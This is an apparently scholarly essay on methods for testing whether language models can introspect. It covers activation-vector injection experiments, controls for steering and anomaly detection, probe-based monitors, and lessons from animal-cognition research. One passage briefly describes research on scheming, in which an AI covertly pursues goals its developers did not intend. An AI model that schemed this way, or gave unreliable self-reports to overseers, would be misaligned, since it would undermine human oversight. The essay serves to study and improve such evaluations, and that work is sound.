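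An injected "bread" vector may make a model say it is thinking about bread without having registered anything about its own state, a problem that *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes in general terms. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested for this by injecting the same vectors and asking Gemma only for the first word that came to mind. Gemma named the concept in 3% of trials, compared with 31% when they asked about injected thoughts. This suggests that more than ordinary steering is involved, but the 3% baseline may depend on how the question is worded. Without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word and about 2% when asked for the first word that comes to mind. Testing several versions of the baseline question would make the comparison more convincing.

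The model may also be responding to anything odd, whether in its activations or in the text. In Lindsey's trials, an injection and an unusual internal state always occurred together, so both explanations predicted the same answers. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two explanations with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts.

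That result alone is only moderately damaging, because the models had to choose between an injected thought and no injection, and a prompt about an obsession arguably resembles an injected thought. But the models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation when Singh and colleagues added "text manipulation" as a third option. This is good evidence against specificity in those models, but it can't settle the question for Opus 4.1, since only Anthropic can run the test on that model.

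Lindsey's results with random vectors are also consistent with a general anomaly detector. The model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials, although the random vectors had to be much stronger than the concept vectors.

### Evidence about normal operation

Lindsey came closest to testing normal operation in a different experiment, which used a feature that lets users write part of Claude's reply. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. It was more likely to answer that it had meant the word when Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector while it read the sentence. Injecting vectors for other words did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply.

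This suggests the model checks its reply against earlier activations. The vector may have resembled a plan to say "bread", or it may just have made bread seem relevant to the sentence. The evidence also comes from an artificial activation. A better test would let the model choose a word, remove the earlier activation that predicts that word, and see whether the model then denies having meant to say it.

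Evidence for the last claim in the table is harder to get. Lindsey defines introspection partly as having an internal representation of one's own state, and says the experiments don't directly show that the model has one. Singh and colleagues explain why more accurate detection would not be enough. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large could detect injections very reliably, but few people would call it introspection.

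Information about an injection can also be present in a model without showing up in its answers. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found that their answers were no better than chance at separating real interventions from shams. But Ferrara also trained probes on two of the models, and these detected the interventions with 75% and 96% accuracy. These results don't contradict the positive ones in models with 27 billion parameters or more, though the difference may be due to method as well as size.

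The result also depended on which response was measured. One of Ferrara's models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after a real intervention than after a sham one. If we picked one real and one sham trial at random, we could use its confidence to identify the real one about 65% of the time.

### Where networks differ from animals

A network, unlike a monkey, carries nothing over between trials, so researchers can repeat a trial exactly. They can also record every activation. Sharkey and colleagues note that no biological system allows this level of access, and that neuroscientists usually lack the technology to replace one internal representation with another.

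These advantages justify stricter standards. Researchers can insert and remove a signal on the same prompts, so a claim that a network uses the signal should be supported by both tests. They can also check the route from the signal to the output, which ethologists mostly have to infer from behaviour. But complete recordings make it easier to find a pattern by chance, so testing on new data is even more important than in fieldwork.

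Repeating an experiment exactly also depends on access. An ethologist can send a recording to a colleague at another field site, but outsiders can't inject vectors into a closed model. They can only test whether the result holds in other models.

The comparison is weaker in other ways, because an internal activation has no separate receiver. The "later layers" begin wherever the researcher chooses to intervene, and a component that receives a signal from layer 20 also helps to send the one at layer 40. Researchers who claim that "the model" uses a signal should therefore specify which components read it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identifies such components in Gemma-3-27B. Some features respond soon after an injection and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no".

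An activation also has no history of selection as a signal. Ethologists can expect a call to carry information, because receivers would otherwise evolve to ignore it. Training shapes internal states according to how they affect the output, but a given state need not have developed to convey information. Lindsey points out that models never even encounter injected vectors in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose.

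Researchers can partly make up for this by testing a model at different stages of its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports such a test of OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from several stages. After training on example answers, the model's false alarm rate exceeded its detection rate by 11.5 percentage points. After the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, its detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 9.8 points. These results show when the ability appeared, but not what the model uses it for.

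Finally, researchers often have no natural response for comparison. At Samara, Ducheminsky could compare responses to playbacks with responses to real alarms. Researchers can similarly compare a model's response to an injected "France" vector with its response to a prompt about France. But no ordinary prompt places an unexplained concept in the middle of a network, so nobody knows how a model should respond to one. Researchers should limit claims about detecting injections to injections until they find an everyday situation that the same mechanism handles.

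These limits apply less to messages between AI agents, which have a separate receiver and may develop in training because they help the agents.

### Lessons from research on ape language

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised the chimpanzee Washoe and taught her to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how such stories persuaded many researchers that apes were learning language. The researchers were attached to their animals, collected impressive anecdotes without controls, and never said what result would count against their claims.

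Herb Terrace had hoped that the chimpanzee Nim would one day act as an interpreter. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting many of them. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange, had no grammatical structure. A simpler explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues use this history to criticise research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They ask for fewer anecdotes, better controls, clearer theories and fewer unwarranted claims about what models want or believe, but they don't dismiss the risk.

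The same warnings apply to research on introspection. Lindsey prints vivid replies, including one in which the model describes an injected thought as overly intense, but also reports success rates and warns that the model may invent such details. The prompt also tells the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, "yes" answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. The cue in the main experiment's prompt may explain why the model describes what it detects as a "thought", but it can't explain the difference between injection and control trials, because both used the same prompt.

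Researchers can also underestimate what a system can do. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe early tests suggesting that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects, when the dogs were in fact following the container that the experimenters had used to move a treat. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, warn that failing to detect an ability doesn't prove that it is absent. Ferrara's null result is more informative than most because the test could detect the ability. A model that Ferrara had trained to report interventions scored almost perfectly on it.

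These papers draw different comparisons with AI. Voudouris and colleagues want psychological tests of AI to draw on research on animal minds. Cherep and colleagues use ethology, among other sciences, to test how AI agents behave, and treat such tests as separate from interpretability. A paper by He and colleagues applies ideas from neuroscience to the inner workings of neural networks. Singh and colleagues compare claims of introspection in AI with a debate over whether animals monitor their own uncertainty, which advanced only when researchers combined behavioural and neural evidence. The parallel between playback and patching goes a step further and does not come from these papers. The audit of Lindsey's study does not come from them either, although it relies on their criticisms.

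### Objections to these standards

A dictionary may contain more than 100,000 features, so nobody can put each of them through six kinds of test. But many individual tests take little work. Singh and colleagues' main control needed only a few extra sentences in a prompt, and Lederman and Mahowald ran more than 60,000 injection trials on Qwen alone. Thinking of good rival explanations takes the most effort, so it makes sense to save the full set of tests for features that somebody plans to rely on. Labels that only help researchers browse a dictionary can go untested, as long as researchers treat them as guesses.

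Others may reply that control is enough. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly by whether knowledge of a network's mechanisms helps people predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, and He and colleagues suggest judging interpretability by whether it helps fix or train models. These standards are reasonable for many purposes, such as making emails more formal. A monitor can be useful even if it relies only on a correlation, as Ferrara's probes suggest.

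Joshi and colleagues pointed out the danger that success on a test task may not carry over to the real goal. Cherep and colleagues describe a robot controller that only switched its motors fully on or off. It scored as well as conventional controllers in standard tests, but such behaviour could damage a real machine. If people use a model's reports about itself to decide whether it is safe, they need to know that the reports depend on the relevant internal states outside the test as well.

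The hardest objection to answer is that animal research never settled what signals mean. Ethologists still disagree about whether vervet alarm calls refer to anything. But they did settle narrower questions, such as whether honeybees can use the directions in a dance, and those answers held up when theories later changed.

Singh and colleagues expect networks to be easier in this respect, because researchers can observe all of their internal computations. That should help rule out many explanations, but it may not leave a single correct one, since Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough search can match a network to almost any procedure. When several accounts of what a signal represents fit all the evidence, researchers can still report what the network does with the signal and leave open what it means.
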